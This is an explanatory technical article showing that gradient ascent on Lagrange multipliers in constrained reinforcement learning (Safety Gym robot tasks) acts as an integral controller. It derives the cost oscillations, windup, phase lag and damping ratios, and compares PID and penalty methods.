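# Gradient ascent on Lagrange multipliers as integral feedback control

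## What does a Lagrange multiplier do when a policy is trained under a cost limit?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost that must stay under a limit while the program increases its reward. Lagrangian methods are a popular way to train under such a limit. They subtract the cost, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier λ, from the reward, and raise or lower λ during training according to how far the measured cost is above or below its limit. These methods are simple and tend to bring the cost roughly to its limit, but the cost often oscillates around the limit first. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced these oscillations to the rule that updates λ, which they recognised as an integral controller, a device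 from control engineering.

### The task and the limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated robot tasks that researchers commonly use as a test. In one of its easier tasks, a robot called Point, which can turn and drive forwards or backwards, has to reach a goal area. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else, until the episode ends after 1,000 time steps. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that the robot should avoid but can drive through. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, and each time step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost. The layout changes at random with every episode, so memorising one safe route does not help. Later experiments often run the same tasks in a successor suite, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which kept Point and the other robots.

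The robot's policy is the rule that determines how it acts. For each state (roughly, the robot's sensor readings), the policy gives a probability distribution over the possible actions. In practice, the policy is a neural network, and training it means adjusting its parameters θ.

The reward return J_R and the cost return J_C measure how good a policy is. J_R is the policy's average total reward per episode, and J_C is its average total cost per episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the Safety Gym paper, sets the cost limit d at 25, so a policy complies if, on average, it acts unsafely in no more than 25 of an episode's 1,000 steps. Because J_C is an average, a policy can have an episode with a cost of 40 and still comply if its other episodes bring the average down to 25 or less.

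Such a problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a distribution of starting states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the constrained version by adding one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit, and the goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest J_R. The paper's definition discounts later rewards and costs by a factor slightly below 1 per step. The Safety Gym benchmark uses plain sums, so a cost limit of 25 is easy to read as a count of unsafe steps.

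A policy trained under a cost limit has to keep its cost within the limit, not make it as low as possible. Ray and colleagues point out that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further makes the system no safer in any way that matters. A policy with a cost of 5 under a limit of 25 is therefore over-conservative, and has probably given up reward for nothing. The reward at stake is large. When they trained proximal policy optimisation on the six constrained Point tasks, adding a Lagrange multiplier removed about 95% of the excess over the limit, but also about 65% of the reward return.

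### A price on cost

Gradient-based training needs a single number to improve, and here there are two. The Lagrangian combines them:

L(θ, λ) = J_R − λ (J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the θ that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes it. If a policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive, and increasing λ can make L arbitrarily low. If the policy stays under the limit, J_C − d is negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. The policy with the highest L under the least favourable λ is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward, which is the solution to the original problem. At the solution, either the limit makes no difference and λ is zero, or the cost equals d and λ has some positive value, usually written λ*.

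The multiplier λ sets how much reward the policy loses for each unit of cost. When λ is held fixed, the term λd is constant, so training the policy amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with each step's reward reduced by λ times its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut through a hazard saves time worth 2 units of reward but takes 10 steps inside it, each with a cost of 1. At λ = 0.1, the shortcut still gains 1 unit overall, and training will favour it. At λ = 0.3, it loses 1 unit, and training will move the policy towards the longer way round.

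OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start, so if the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may earn more than careful driving. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine changes during training until the car meets it.

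It is hard to choose a fixed penalty λ before training. If λ is too low, the policy breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy is over-conservative or never learns the task. Ray and colleagues note that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the correct penalty before training has run. Part of the difficulty is that λ converts units of cost into units of reward, so the right value, λ*, depends on how the designer scaled them. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but raises λ* tenfold.

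Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it can be to find penalty weights by hand. They trained agents to navigate to a goal under up to three extra requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven fixed penalty weights, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, all seven weights gave a policy that met it. With the forbidden terrain added, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and still did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 did. A finer grid might have turned up more good combinations, but on any grid the number of training runs multiplies with each new requirement.

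Even with one constraint, the best λ does not carry over from task to task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a different best λ on each of four fairly similar navigation tasks. This variation is why practitioners usually adjust λ automatically while the policy trains.

### One round of training

Training with an adjustable multiplier repeats four steps.

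1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs. For Point, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 time steps, which is 30 episodes.
2. Add up the cost of each episode and take the average. This is the estimate of J_C.
3. Move the multiplier by the step size α times the violation J_C − d, and replace any negative result with zero: λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d)).
4. Change θ a little in the direction that raises J_R − λJ_C, with the new λ as the price.

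Step 3 can be illustrated with values from Spoor and colleagues, who started λ at 0.001 and list a step size of 0.035. If the first batch has an average cost of 60, it exceeds the limit of 25 by 35, so λ rises by 0.035 × 35 = 1.225, to 1.226. If the next batch averages 40, the violation is 15 and λ rises by another 0.525, even though the cost has fallen. The multiplier starts to fall only when a batch averages less than 25. At an average cost of 15, it falls by 0.35 a round.

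The floor at zero matters when λ is small. If λ is 0.2, a decrease of 0.35 would take it to −0.15, and a negative λ would reward the robot for driving into hazards. The update sets λ to zero instead, and the policy then trains on reward alone.

Some papers call step 3 gradient ascent and others call it gradient descent. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). The update to λ is meant to reduce L, so it moves against that slope, and the two minus signs cancel. Papers that minimise a loss put the opposite sign in front of L, so they describe the same update as ascent. The symbol for the step size also varies. Stooke and colleagues write K_I for α, and Spoor and colleagues write η, which many papers use for the policy's learning rate.

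Step 4 is deliberately small. It improves the policy somewhat for the current value of the multiplier λ, but λ changes again before the policy reaches its best. A run of 10 million time steps in batches of 30,000 allows about 330 such rounds. Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise enlarge the change in θ and could destabilise learning.

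To improve the policy, the algorithm has to work out which actions led to which costs, and a single total per episode gives little information about that. Many implementations therefore train a critic alongside the policy. The critic is a learned function that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state or action. A cost critic predicts future cost in the same way. Stooke and colleagues keep the two critics separate because λ can change quickly, and a critic trained on reward and cost combined at one value of λ would be out of date as soon as λ changed.

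### Feedback control

Feedback control means measuring a result and using the measurement to correct the next action. In a heated room, for example, the setpoint is the temperature chosen on the thermostat, say 20 °C. A thermometer measures the room, and the error is the difference between the setpoint and the reading. The controller is the rule inside the thermostat that turns errors into a valve opening on the radiator. The plant is whatever the controller acts on, here the radiator and the room together. Its input is the valve opening, and its output is the room temperature, which takes time to respond.

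One possible rule for the thermostat is to open the valve by 20% for every degree the room is currently below its 20 °C target. This is proportional control, and it can leave the room below its target. If the room needs the valve 30% open to hold its temperature on a winter day, it will settle at 18.5 °C, because the valve stays 30% open only while the room is 1.5 degrees too cold. If the room reached 20 °C, the valve would shut and the room would cool again.

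A thermostat can instead use integral control, which keeps a running total of the error. Every minute it adds the current error to the total and sets the valve in proportion to the total. At 18.5 °C the total keeps growing and the valve keeps opening, so the room cannot settle below the setpoint. At 20 °C the error is zero, so the total stops changing and can hold the valve at 30% indefinitely. Integral control removes the standing error but makes the valve setting depend on past errors. After a cold morning, the total may be far larger than needed by the time the room reaches 20 °C, and it falls only while the room is above 20 °C.

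Each part of the heating system has a counterpart in constrained training.

| Part | Heated room | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 20 °C | Cost limit d |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Average cost of the latest batch |
| Error | Setpoint minus reading | Violation, J_C − d |
| Controller | Rule inside the thermostat | Rule that updates λ |
| Control input | Valve opening | Multiplier λ |
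| Plant | Radiator and room | Policy learning, with λ going in and cost coming out |

The comparison with a thermostat is inexact because a room can be too warm as well as too cold, whereas a robot that never touches a hazard breaks no rule. Still, the update lowers λ whenever the cost is under 25, and as λ falls, training for reward tends to push the cost back up. In a task where hazards lie on the way to the goal, the limit therefore acts as a setpoint, with reward-seeking raising the cost and the multiplier lowering it. The update is an integral controller because the multiplier, like the thermostat's running total, carries over what it gained or lost in every earlier round.

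## Why is the multiplier update an integral controller?

A little algebra turns the multiplier's running total into an explicit sum. Write eₖ for the violation J_C − d in round k, and ignore the floor at zero for now. Each round adds α times the latest violation, so λ₁ = λ₀ + αe₀, and λ₂ = λ₁ + αe₁ = λ₀ + α(e₀ + e₁). After k rounds,

λₖ = λ₀ + α (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₖ₋₁)

λ equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past violations, so α is the integral gain. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes gradient ascent on a multiplier as the accumulation of violations over time. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same sum for violations estimated from small batches of data, and warns that the noise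 in those estimates also accumulates in λ.

The sum gives old violations the same weight as new ones. In the earlier example, where λ started at 0.001 and α was 0.035, batch costs of 60, 40 and 15 give violations that add up to 40, so λ ends at 0.001 + 0.035 × 40 = 1.401. The same costs in the order 40, 15, 60 also leave λ at 1.401. A policy whose cost has just fallen to 15 can therefore train under the same cost penalty as one whose cost has just risen to 60.

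Engineers often combine the integral term with a proportional term and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing, to make a PID controller. Stooke and colleagues used a PID controller to set λ. Setting its proportional and derivative gains to zero recovers the ordinary Lagrangian update.

The floor's only effect on the sum is to restart it whenever λ reaches zero. Suppose an early policy hardly moves and has a cost of 15 in each of 100 rounds. Without the floor, its violations of −10 would add up to −1,000. If the policy then learned to rush to its goals at a cost of 60, the total would take 29 rounds to climb back above zero. Engineers call this problem integrator windup. With the floor, λ starts to rise in the first round over the limit. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) gives windup as one reason why a pure integrator does not suit an inequality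 constraint such as a cost limit.

### The policy as the plant

Stooke and colleagues wrote constrained training in the standard form for a system under feedback control:

θₖ₊₁ = F(θₖ, λₖ)

yₖ = J_C(θₖ)

λₖ = h(y₀, …, yₖ, d)

The plant F is the policy update, and its state is the policy parameters θ, which carry over from one round to the next. The controller h turns the measurements y and the setpoint d into the control input λ. Many rules could serve as h, and the Lagrangian method uses the running sum.

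If the policy learns by plain gradient steps, F splits into two parts:

θₖ₊₁ = f(θₖ) + g(θₖ) λₖ, where f(θ) = θ + η∇J_R and g(θ) = −η∇J_C

Here η is the policy step size. The gradient ∇J_R is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the reward return fastest, and ∇J_C is the same for cost. So f gives the parameters that the next round would produce if cost were ignored. The term g(θ)λ moves the parameters towards lower cost, by an amount proportional to λ. The parameters stop changing when the reward and cost steps cancel, which happens when ∇J_R = λ∇J_C.

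Control theorists call a system of this form control-affine, meaning that f and g can be arbitrarily complicated but the input appears only as a factor multiplying g. Stooke and colleagues wanted this form because such systems are easier to analyse and control, even when, as here, no formula for f or g is known. In practice they divide the gradient by 1 + λ, which breaks the form because λ also appears in the denominator. They show that using u = λ/(1 + λ) as the input instead of λ restores it. The policy gradient is then (1 − u)∇J_R − u∇J_C, so u is the share of the weight on cost. This share rises more slowly as λ grows. Raising λ from 1 to 2 moves it from 0.50 to 0.67, while raising λ from 9 to 10 moves it only from 0.90 to 0.91.

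Many practical algorithms take more complicated steps than a plain gradient step. Sohrabi and colleagues therefore treat the model update as a black box that can contain any optimiser. They assume only that a higher multiplier leads to a lower constraint violation.

### Where the multiplier can rest

Each update changes λ by α times the violation, so λ stays constant only if the cost equals the limit, or if λ is zero and the cost is below the limit. If the policy has also stopped changing, then ∇J_R = λ∇J_C, and together these are the standard conditions for a solution of the constrained problem. For equality constraints, *A Unified Control-Theoretic Framework for Saddle-Point Dynamics in Constrained Optimization* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) proves that the resting points of the feedback loop are exactly the stationary points of the problem if the integral gain is positive.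 In neural network training, a stationary point is not necessarily the best feasible policy.

With integral control, the designer therefore doesn't have to search for λ*. If the designer rescales the rewards and λ* becomes ten times larger, the same rule moves λ toward the new value, although it takes longer at the same α.

The rule also follows λ* when it moves. Stooke and colleagues note that the upward pressure on cost can change as a policy learns to earn reward, so a λ that keeps cost at the limit early in training may not do so later. The limit can also change. *A Control Perspective for Centralized and Distributed Convex Optimization* (Wang and Elia, 2011) treats the target value in a constraint as a command to the system, like the temperature set on a thermostat. When the constraints changed in a test problem of placing mobile agents among fixed points, the system adapted.

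Even if λ₀ equals λ*, an untrained policy with a cost of 60 violates the constraint by 35, which immediately moves λ away from λ*.

The sum also limits the average violation. Rearranging it gives a total violation over k rounds of (λₖ − λ₀)/α, or less if λ has hit the floor along the way. Suppose λ starts near zero and reaches 3.5 after 330 rounds, with α = 0.035. The violations then total at most 100, or about 0.3 per round, so the average measured cost is no higher than 25.3. This bounds only the average, so a policy that alternates between costs of 45 and 5 would satisfy it while breaking the limit of 25 half the time. The bound also applies only to measured cost. If the batches underestimated the true cost by 3 on average, the loop would settle at a true cost of 28.

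If no policy can meet the limit, λ rises without bound. For example, if the lowest achievable cost is 30, the violation never falls below 5, so λ keeps increasing. Platt and Barr (1988) described the same behaviour for contradictory constraints in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, an early paper on constraints in neural networks. If one constraint requires x = 0 and another requires x = 1, the system settles on a compromise between them, but the multipliers diverge unless the designer caps them.

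### Penalties and proportional control

A quadratic penalty also discourages violations. Whenever the cost J_C is above the limit d, the designer subtracts (c/2)(J_C − d)² from the reward return, where c is the strength of the penalty. This adds −c(J_C − d)∇J_C to the gradient. The multiplier contributes −λ∇J_C, so the penalty acts like a multiplier with value c(J_C − d), which makes it a proportional controller with gain c. A fixed penalty weight involves no feedback because it doesn't change with the cost.

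The penalty leaves a standing error, like the proportional thermostat that left the room at 18.5 °C. Suppose a policy trained on reward alone settles at a cost of 60, and each unit of λ lowers the settled cost by 10, so J_C = 60 − 10λ. Holding the cost at 25 then requires λ = 3.5. A penalty of strength c acts like λ = ce, where e is the violation, so e = 35 − 10ce, which gives e = 35/(1 + 10c). The violation is 17.5 at c = 1/10, 3.2 at c = 1, and still 0.35 at c = 10. An integral controller can settle only where the violation is zero, whatever the value of α.

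One remedy is to make c very large, but that makes training harder. Platt and Barr compared penalties to rubber bands that pull the system towards the constraint, and remarked that a machine built out of rubber bands would not hold together perfectly. With a strong penalty, the system meets the constraints quickly but gets stuck in a poor solution. The function to minimise also develops steep canyons with gently sloping floors, which are hard to descend numerically. They pointed out that a multiplier lets the designer choose how fast the system meets the constraint without giving up accuracy.

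Droge, Kawashima and Egerstedt (2013), in *Continuous-time Proportional-Integral Distributed Optimization for Networked Systems*, reached the same conclusion about a network of agents that must agree on shared variables. Each agent keeps its own copy of the variables, and the constraint is that all the copies match. A correction proportional to the present disagreement leaves a constant error, and an integral term removes it. Droge and colleagues add that integral control reduces damping, which causes more oscillation, more overshoot and slower convergence.

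### How cost responds to the multiplier

The feedback corrects violations only if raising λ lowers the cost. If raising λ increased the cost instead, each violation would lead to a larger one, like a thermostat that turns off the radiator whenever the room is cold. Platt and Barr faced this problem when choosing the direction of the multiplier update. Gradient descent on the combined loss in both the parameters and λ tends to move away from the solution. They reversed the sign of the λ update and showed that the solution then attracts the system under suitable conditions.

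The steady-state gain of a plant is the amount by which its output eventually changes for each unit of input, once the plant has settled. In the example above, it is −10. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived it for constrained training in general. For a fixed λ, let θ(λ) be the parameters that minimise the loss −J_R + λJ_C. At the minimum, the slope is zero:

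−∇J_R + λ∇J_C = 0

If λ rises slightly, θ has to shift until the slope is zero again. How far it shifts depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the slope changes as θ moves. Differentiating the condition with respect to λ gives H(dθ/dλ) + ∇J_C = 0, so dθ/dλ = −H⁻¹∇J_C. Multiplying this shift by the slope of the cost gives the change in cost:

dJ_C/dλ = −∇J_Cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇J_C

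Zhang and colleagues assume that −J_R and J_C are strongly convex, which means their upward curvature stays above some positive minimum everywhere. Then ∇J_CᵀH⁻¹∇J_C is positive for any non-zero gradient, and the minus sign in front of it makes the gain negative, so the settled cost falls as λ rises. The gain is large in magnitude where the loss is nearly flat, because a small change in λ then moves the minimum a long way. In the example, a reward return of −(J_C − 60)²/20 gives a curvature of 0.1, whose inverse is 10, so the gain is −10.

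Strong convexity is not a realistic assumption for a neural network policy, but even without it, there are two reasons to expect that raising λ will not raise the cost. First, in a single small gradient step, an extra unit of λ adds −η∇J_C to the parameters and so changes the cost by about −η‖∇J_C‖², which is never positive. Second, the same holds for policies that are fully optimised for their λ. Suppose policy A is the best at λ = 1 and policy B is the best at λ = 2. Then A has at least as high a value of J_R − J_C as B, and B has at least as high a value of J_R − 2J_C as A. Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and shows that B's cost is no higher than A's. Real training takes many noisy steps without ever fully optimising the policy for one λ, so neither argument guarantees that the cost will fall after every rise in λ, but they make it unlikely that the cost will persistently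 rise with λ.

The two calculations can give very different results. With η = 0.5 in the example, an extra unit of λ lowers the cost by 0.5 in the next round, but by 10 if it stays in place until the policy settles.

### Who had the idea first

The update is much older than its description as a controller. In 1958, the economists Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa studied a continuous-time version, in which the variables follow gradient descent on the Lagrangian while the multipliers follow gradient ascent. Hestenes and Powell published the related method of multipliers in 1969. Platt and Barr adapted it to neural networks and explained the resulting motion by comparing it to a damped mass.

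Control theorists connected these dynamics to feedback well before the idea reached reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trace the connection to Feijer and Paganini, who analysed the stability of the dynamics in 2010 and applied them to networks. In 2011, Wang and Elia represented the dynamics as a block diagram of a feedback loop. For a problem in which networked agents must agree, they also showed that adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian replaces the integrator with a proportional-integral controller. Droge and colleagues then wrote the multiplier explicitly as the sum of a proportional term and an integral term.

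In 2020, Stooke and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, they were the first to consider a proportional-integral update for a learned Lagrange multiplier. That claim is too broad for constrained optimisation in general, because Droge and colleagues had written such a rule for convex problems seven years earlier. The closest precedent Stooke and colleagues discuss is a 1998 paper in which Song and Leland viewed constrained neural networks in terms of control but derived only proportional rules. The new contribution by Stooke and colleagues appears to be applying the update to safe reinforcement learning, where they tested the extra terms on simulated robots. Later papers sometimes credit them with more. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, say that Stooke's group revealed that solving a constrained problem can be framed as a feedback control system, but Wang and Elia had already framed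 it that way.

More formal treatments followed. In *A feedback control approach to convex optimization with inequality constraints*, Cerone, Fosson and colleagues (2024) designed a proportional-integral method whose proportional term simplifies the proof of fast convergence for smooth, strongly convex problems. Zhang and colleagues built a reinforcement learning framework in which other feedback controllers can update λ, and used it to try a controller that looks several steps ahead. Centorrino and colleagues show in *Unified* which known method each combination of PID terms produces. Integral control alone gives the 1958 dynamics of Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa, and adding a proportional term gives the augmented Lagrangian, which combines the multiplier with a quadratic penalty. *SPPID* extends the framework to inequality constraints. Its convergence proofs require convexity or a start close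 to a solution, so they do not cover training a neural network policy from scratch.

### Gradient descent as integral control

Some papers describe unconstrained gradient descent as integral control. Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, interpret common optimisation algorithms as controllers that drive the gradient of the objective to zero, with the gradient as the error and the parameters as the controller's output. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the negative gradient to the parameters, so the parameters are a running sum of past gradients. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) likewise represents gradient descent as an integrator with the negative gradient as its input.

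Stooke and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by An and others that describes stochastic gradient descent as proportional control. Gradient descent can also be described as integral control, depending on what counts as the output. Each step is proportional to the present gradient, but the position after many steps reflects all the past gradients. The multiplier update is integral control because the policy update responds to λ itself, which is a running sum of violations, and not to the latest change in λ, which is proportional to the present violation. With plain gradient steps, constrained training therefore contains two accumulators in one loop, because λ adds up violations and θ adds up gradients that depend on λ.

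## Why does cost overshoot its limit in both directions?

Gradient ascent raises λ in every round where the cost is above its limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. λ therefore peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and the large penalty keeps pushing the cost down after that. While the cost is below the limit, λ falls. It reaches its lowest value just as the cost rises back to the limit, when a higher penalty would have helped slow the rise.

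The table shows the overshoot round by round for the earlier example, a policy that settles at a cost of 60 without a penalty. The cost limit is 25, and holding the cost there takes a λ of 3.5. The step sizes are still 0.5 for the policy and 0.035 for the multiplier. The values come from applying the two updates in turn to this invented policy, not from measurements.

| Rounds of training | Cost | λ | Stage |
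|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | Start |
| 13 | 25 | 10.0 | Cost reaches the limit, λ peaks |
| 23 | 6 | 6.0 | Cost at its lowest |
| 37 | 25 | 0 | Cost returns to the limit, λ at its lowest |
| 47 | 35 | 2.2 | Cost peaks again |

After 13 rounds, λ is almost three times the 3.5 that would hold this policy's cost steady at the limit of 25. Some excess is unavoidable, because the cost can only be falling as it crosses the limit if λ is above 3.5. At a step size of 0.035, removing the surplus of 6.5 takes violations that add up to about −186, which accumulate over 14 rounds of over-conservative behaviour. The same reasoning applies on the way back up, when λ is too low and only new violations can raise it.

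Sohrabi and colleagues measured the downward overshoot outside reinforcement learning. They trained an image classifier under the constraint that each layer keep at most 30% of its connections, with one multiplier per layer. With ordinary gradient ascent on the multipliers, every layer ended up roughly 5 to 28 percentage points sparser than required, which reduced the network's accuracy.

They also tried dual restarts, a rule that resets a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint is strictly satisfied. If the leftover sum causes the overshoot, erasing it then should prevent the overshoot, and it did. The layers finished 0 to 1.2 points above the limit, and accuracy on the training images rose from 92% to 95%. The rule is less suitable for a robot whose cost is averaged over a few noisy episodes, because one lucky batch would erase a penalty that is still needed.

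### A quarter of a cycle behind

The timing follows from the sum alone. Suppose the violation swings steadily up and down as A sin(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω is its frequency in radians per unit of time. Adding up the violations and multiplying by α gives

λ = constant − (αA/ω) cos(ωt)

The violation peaks a quarter of the way through its cycle, and λ peaks halfway through, when the violation is back at zero. So λ trails the violation by a quarter of a cycle. Engineers call this the integrator's 90° phase lag, since a full cycle is 360°. In the table, λ reaches its low point 14 rounds after the cost does, in a cycle of about 48 rounds. This lag is slightly more than a quarter of a cycle because the swings are shrinking.

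Stooke and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, on a Safety Gym task called DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200. Under the ordinary Lagrangian update, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ lagging the cost by 90°. They described this lag as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

When Stooke and colleagues added proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier update on the same task, the oscillations mostly disappeared. This is better evidence that the multiplier caused them than λ's quarter-cycle lag behind the cost. Any running sum lags a steady oscillation by a quarter of a cycle, so λ would have followed the cost in the same way if something else had made the cost rise and fall.

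Making the multiplier move faster does not reduce its lag, because α in the formula above changes how far λ swings but not when it turns. Some later papers nevertheless describe the lag as slowness. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the alternation between violations and over-conservative policies to multiplier adjustments that lag behind rapid shifts in the policy's behaviour. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that integral control reacts slowly and list phase lag among the causes of oscillation.

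One remedy that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose is to compare the cost with a moving target instead of the fixed limit d. The target starts at the policy's current cost and descends smoothly to d. This keeps the largest violations from accumulating in the sum early in training, when an unsafe policy is far above its limit.

### A model with one adjustable number

How far the cost overshoots depends on how quickly the policy responds to λ. The simplest model that includes this response describes the policy by a single number x, such as how boldly the robot drives. The reward return is rx − ax²/2, which rises with boldness until x = r/a and then falls. The cost return is cx, with a limit of d.

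If the rounds are small enough to treat training as continuous, the policy climbs the slope of reward minus λ times cost, and the multiplier accumulates the violation:

x′ = η(r − ax − cλ)

λ′ = α(cx − d)

A prime denotes a rate of change. Both rates are zero when x* = d/c and λ* = (r − ax*)/c. Differentiating the first equation gives x″ = −ηax′ − ηcλ′. Substituting the second equation for λ′, and writing cx − d as c(x − x*), gives

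x″ + ηa x′ + ηαc² (x − x*) = 0

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The x − x* term is the spring, which pulls the policy towards the limit, and the x′ term is the friction, which resists movement in either direction. Without friction, the policy would oscillate at the natural frequency ω₀ = c√(ηα).

The damping ratio ζ compares the friction with the least amount that would prevent oscillation. In the standard form of the equation, the coefficient of x′ is 2ζω₀, so

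ζ = ηa / (2c√(ηα)) = (a/2c) √(η/α)

If the damping ratio ζ is below 1, x overshoots the limit and oscillates around it; otherwise, x approaches the limit without passing it. All the friction comes from a, the curvature of the reward, which means that each further step towards caution loses more reward than the last. Quadrupling α halves ζ because it stiffens the spring without changing the friction.

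Only the ratio of the two step sizes affects ζ. If a designer halves both η and α, the policy goes through the same overshoots at half the speed. The effect of a given α also depends on the scale of the reward. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards in a Point task by 10 or 0.1 and scaled α by the same factor, the learning dynamics stayed the same.

Suppose η, a, c and d are all 1, and r is 2. The policy that ignores cost then has x = 2. The limit requires x = 1, and holding x there requires λ = 1. Training starts at x = 2 with λ = 0, so x stays at 2 until λ begins to rise.

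With α = 1, ζ is 0.5. λ reaches 1.30 as the cost crosses the limit, and x then dips to about 0.84. As x rises again, λ falls to a minimum of 0.95 and x peaks at 1.03. Each overshoot is about 16% of the previous one, so the oscillation is barely noticeable after the first dip.

A general formula gives that 16%. From rest at one extreme, x takes half a cycle to reach the other, a time of π/(ω₀√(1 − ζ²)). Meanwhile the swing decays at the rate ζω₀. Multiplying the two gives the overshoot as a fraction of the initial distance from the limit:

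overshoot = e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

A control textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University gives the same formula as a percentage. The next table applies it to four multiplier step sizes. The reward column shows the reward return when cost is lowest. For comparison, the return is 1.50 when cost is exactly at the limit.

| α | ζ | Highest λ | Lowest cost | Reward at lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
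| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 5.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

With α = 25, the policy at its low point earns only a third of the reward that the cost limit allows. Shortly afterward, λ reaches its floor of zero and the linear formula stops applying. Under the formula, the cost would rebound to 1.53, but it reaches only about 1.17 because λ cannot go negative and push the cost higher.

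The fastest step size without overshoot is α = 0.25, where ζ = 1. The general formula is ηa²/(4c²), which gives about 0.00125 for the policy with a cost of 60, 28 times smaller than the 0.035 used there. With the smaller step size, that policy would take about 184 rounds to bring its cost below 27, compared with 13 rounds to reach 25 with the larger one.

Gradient ascent can reach a damping ratio of 1 without a proportional term at α = 0.25, according to the formula Sohrabi and colleagues give for the same one-variable system. They concluded that it cannot, which is true for the gain they plotted (equivalent to α = 1) but not in general.

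A good setting may be harder to find on more complex problems. Sohrabi and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on a two-variable problem with a curved constraint. It failed to reach the best solution at α = 0.005 and reached it at α = 0.01, but with oscillations.

The model also fails to match one of the robot results. On DoggoGoal2, where Doggo has to reach goals under a cost limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues raised α over a wide range. The oscillations became faster, as the formula for ω₀ predicts, but they also shrank and eventually disappeared. In the model, a larger α makes the first overshoot deeper. One likely reason is that the model's reward function never changes, whereas a robot that is still learning keeps finding new ways to earn reward that raise its cost, and a faster multiplier counters that increase sooner.

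### Friction in a policy with many parameters

Platt and Barr derived the general version of this oscillator in 1988, for any number of parameters and any smooth objective. Let f be the loss, here −J_R, and let g be the violation J_C − d. With the multiplier step size that Stooke and colleagues added, and a policy step size of 1, their equation is

x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

Here x is the list of all the parameters, and A is the damping matrix, built from the curvatures of the loss and the cost. In the one-number model, the loss has curvature a and the cost has none, so A equals a and the equation reduces to the earlier one.

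Platt and Barr used an energy argument to show when the motion settles. A moving mass on a spring has kinetic energy from its speed and potential energy from the stretch of the spring. The corresponding total here is

E = ½|x′|² + ½αg²

The energy changes at the rate −x′ᵀA x′. If A is positive definite, this rate is negative whenever the policy is moving, so the energy falls until the policy stops moving with its constraint met.

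The energy also explains the overshoot. When the cost reaches the limit, the spring's potential energy is zero, but the policy is still changing, and its remaining kinetic energy carries it past the limit. In the one-number model, friction has removed 91% of the initial energy by then at α = 1, but only 29% at α = 25, because the policy reaches the limit much faster.

The second part of A depends on λ, so in a real policy the friction changes during training. A larger λ adds friction where the cost function curves upwards and removes it where the function curves downwards, as it does when the cost levels off near a maximum. A fixed damping ratio can therefore only approximately describe a neural network policy, and only near one point.

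Platt and Barr reported that strengthening the constraint produces damped oscillations, and that strengthening it further makes the oscillations faster and convergence slower. The one-number model also predicts damped oscillations that get faster, but it doesn't predict slower convergence. Once ζ is below 1, the oscillations shrink at the rate ηa/2 regardless of α, so a larger α produces more oscillations within the same settling time.

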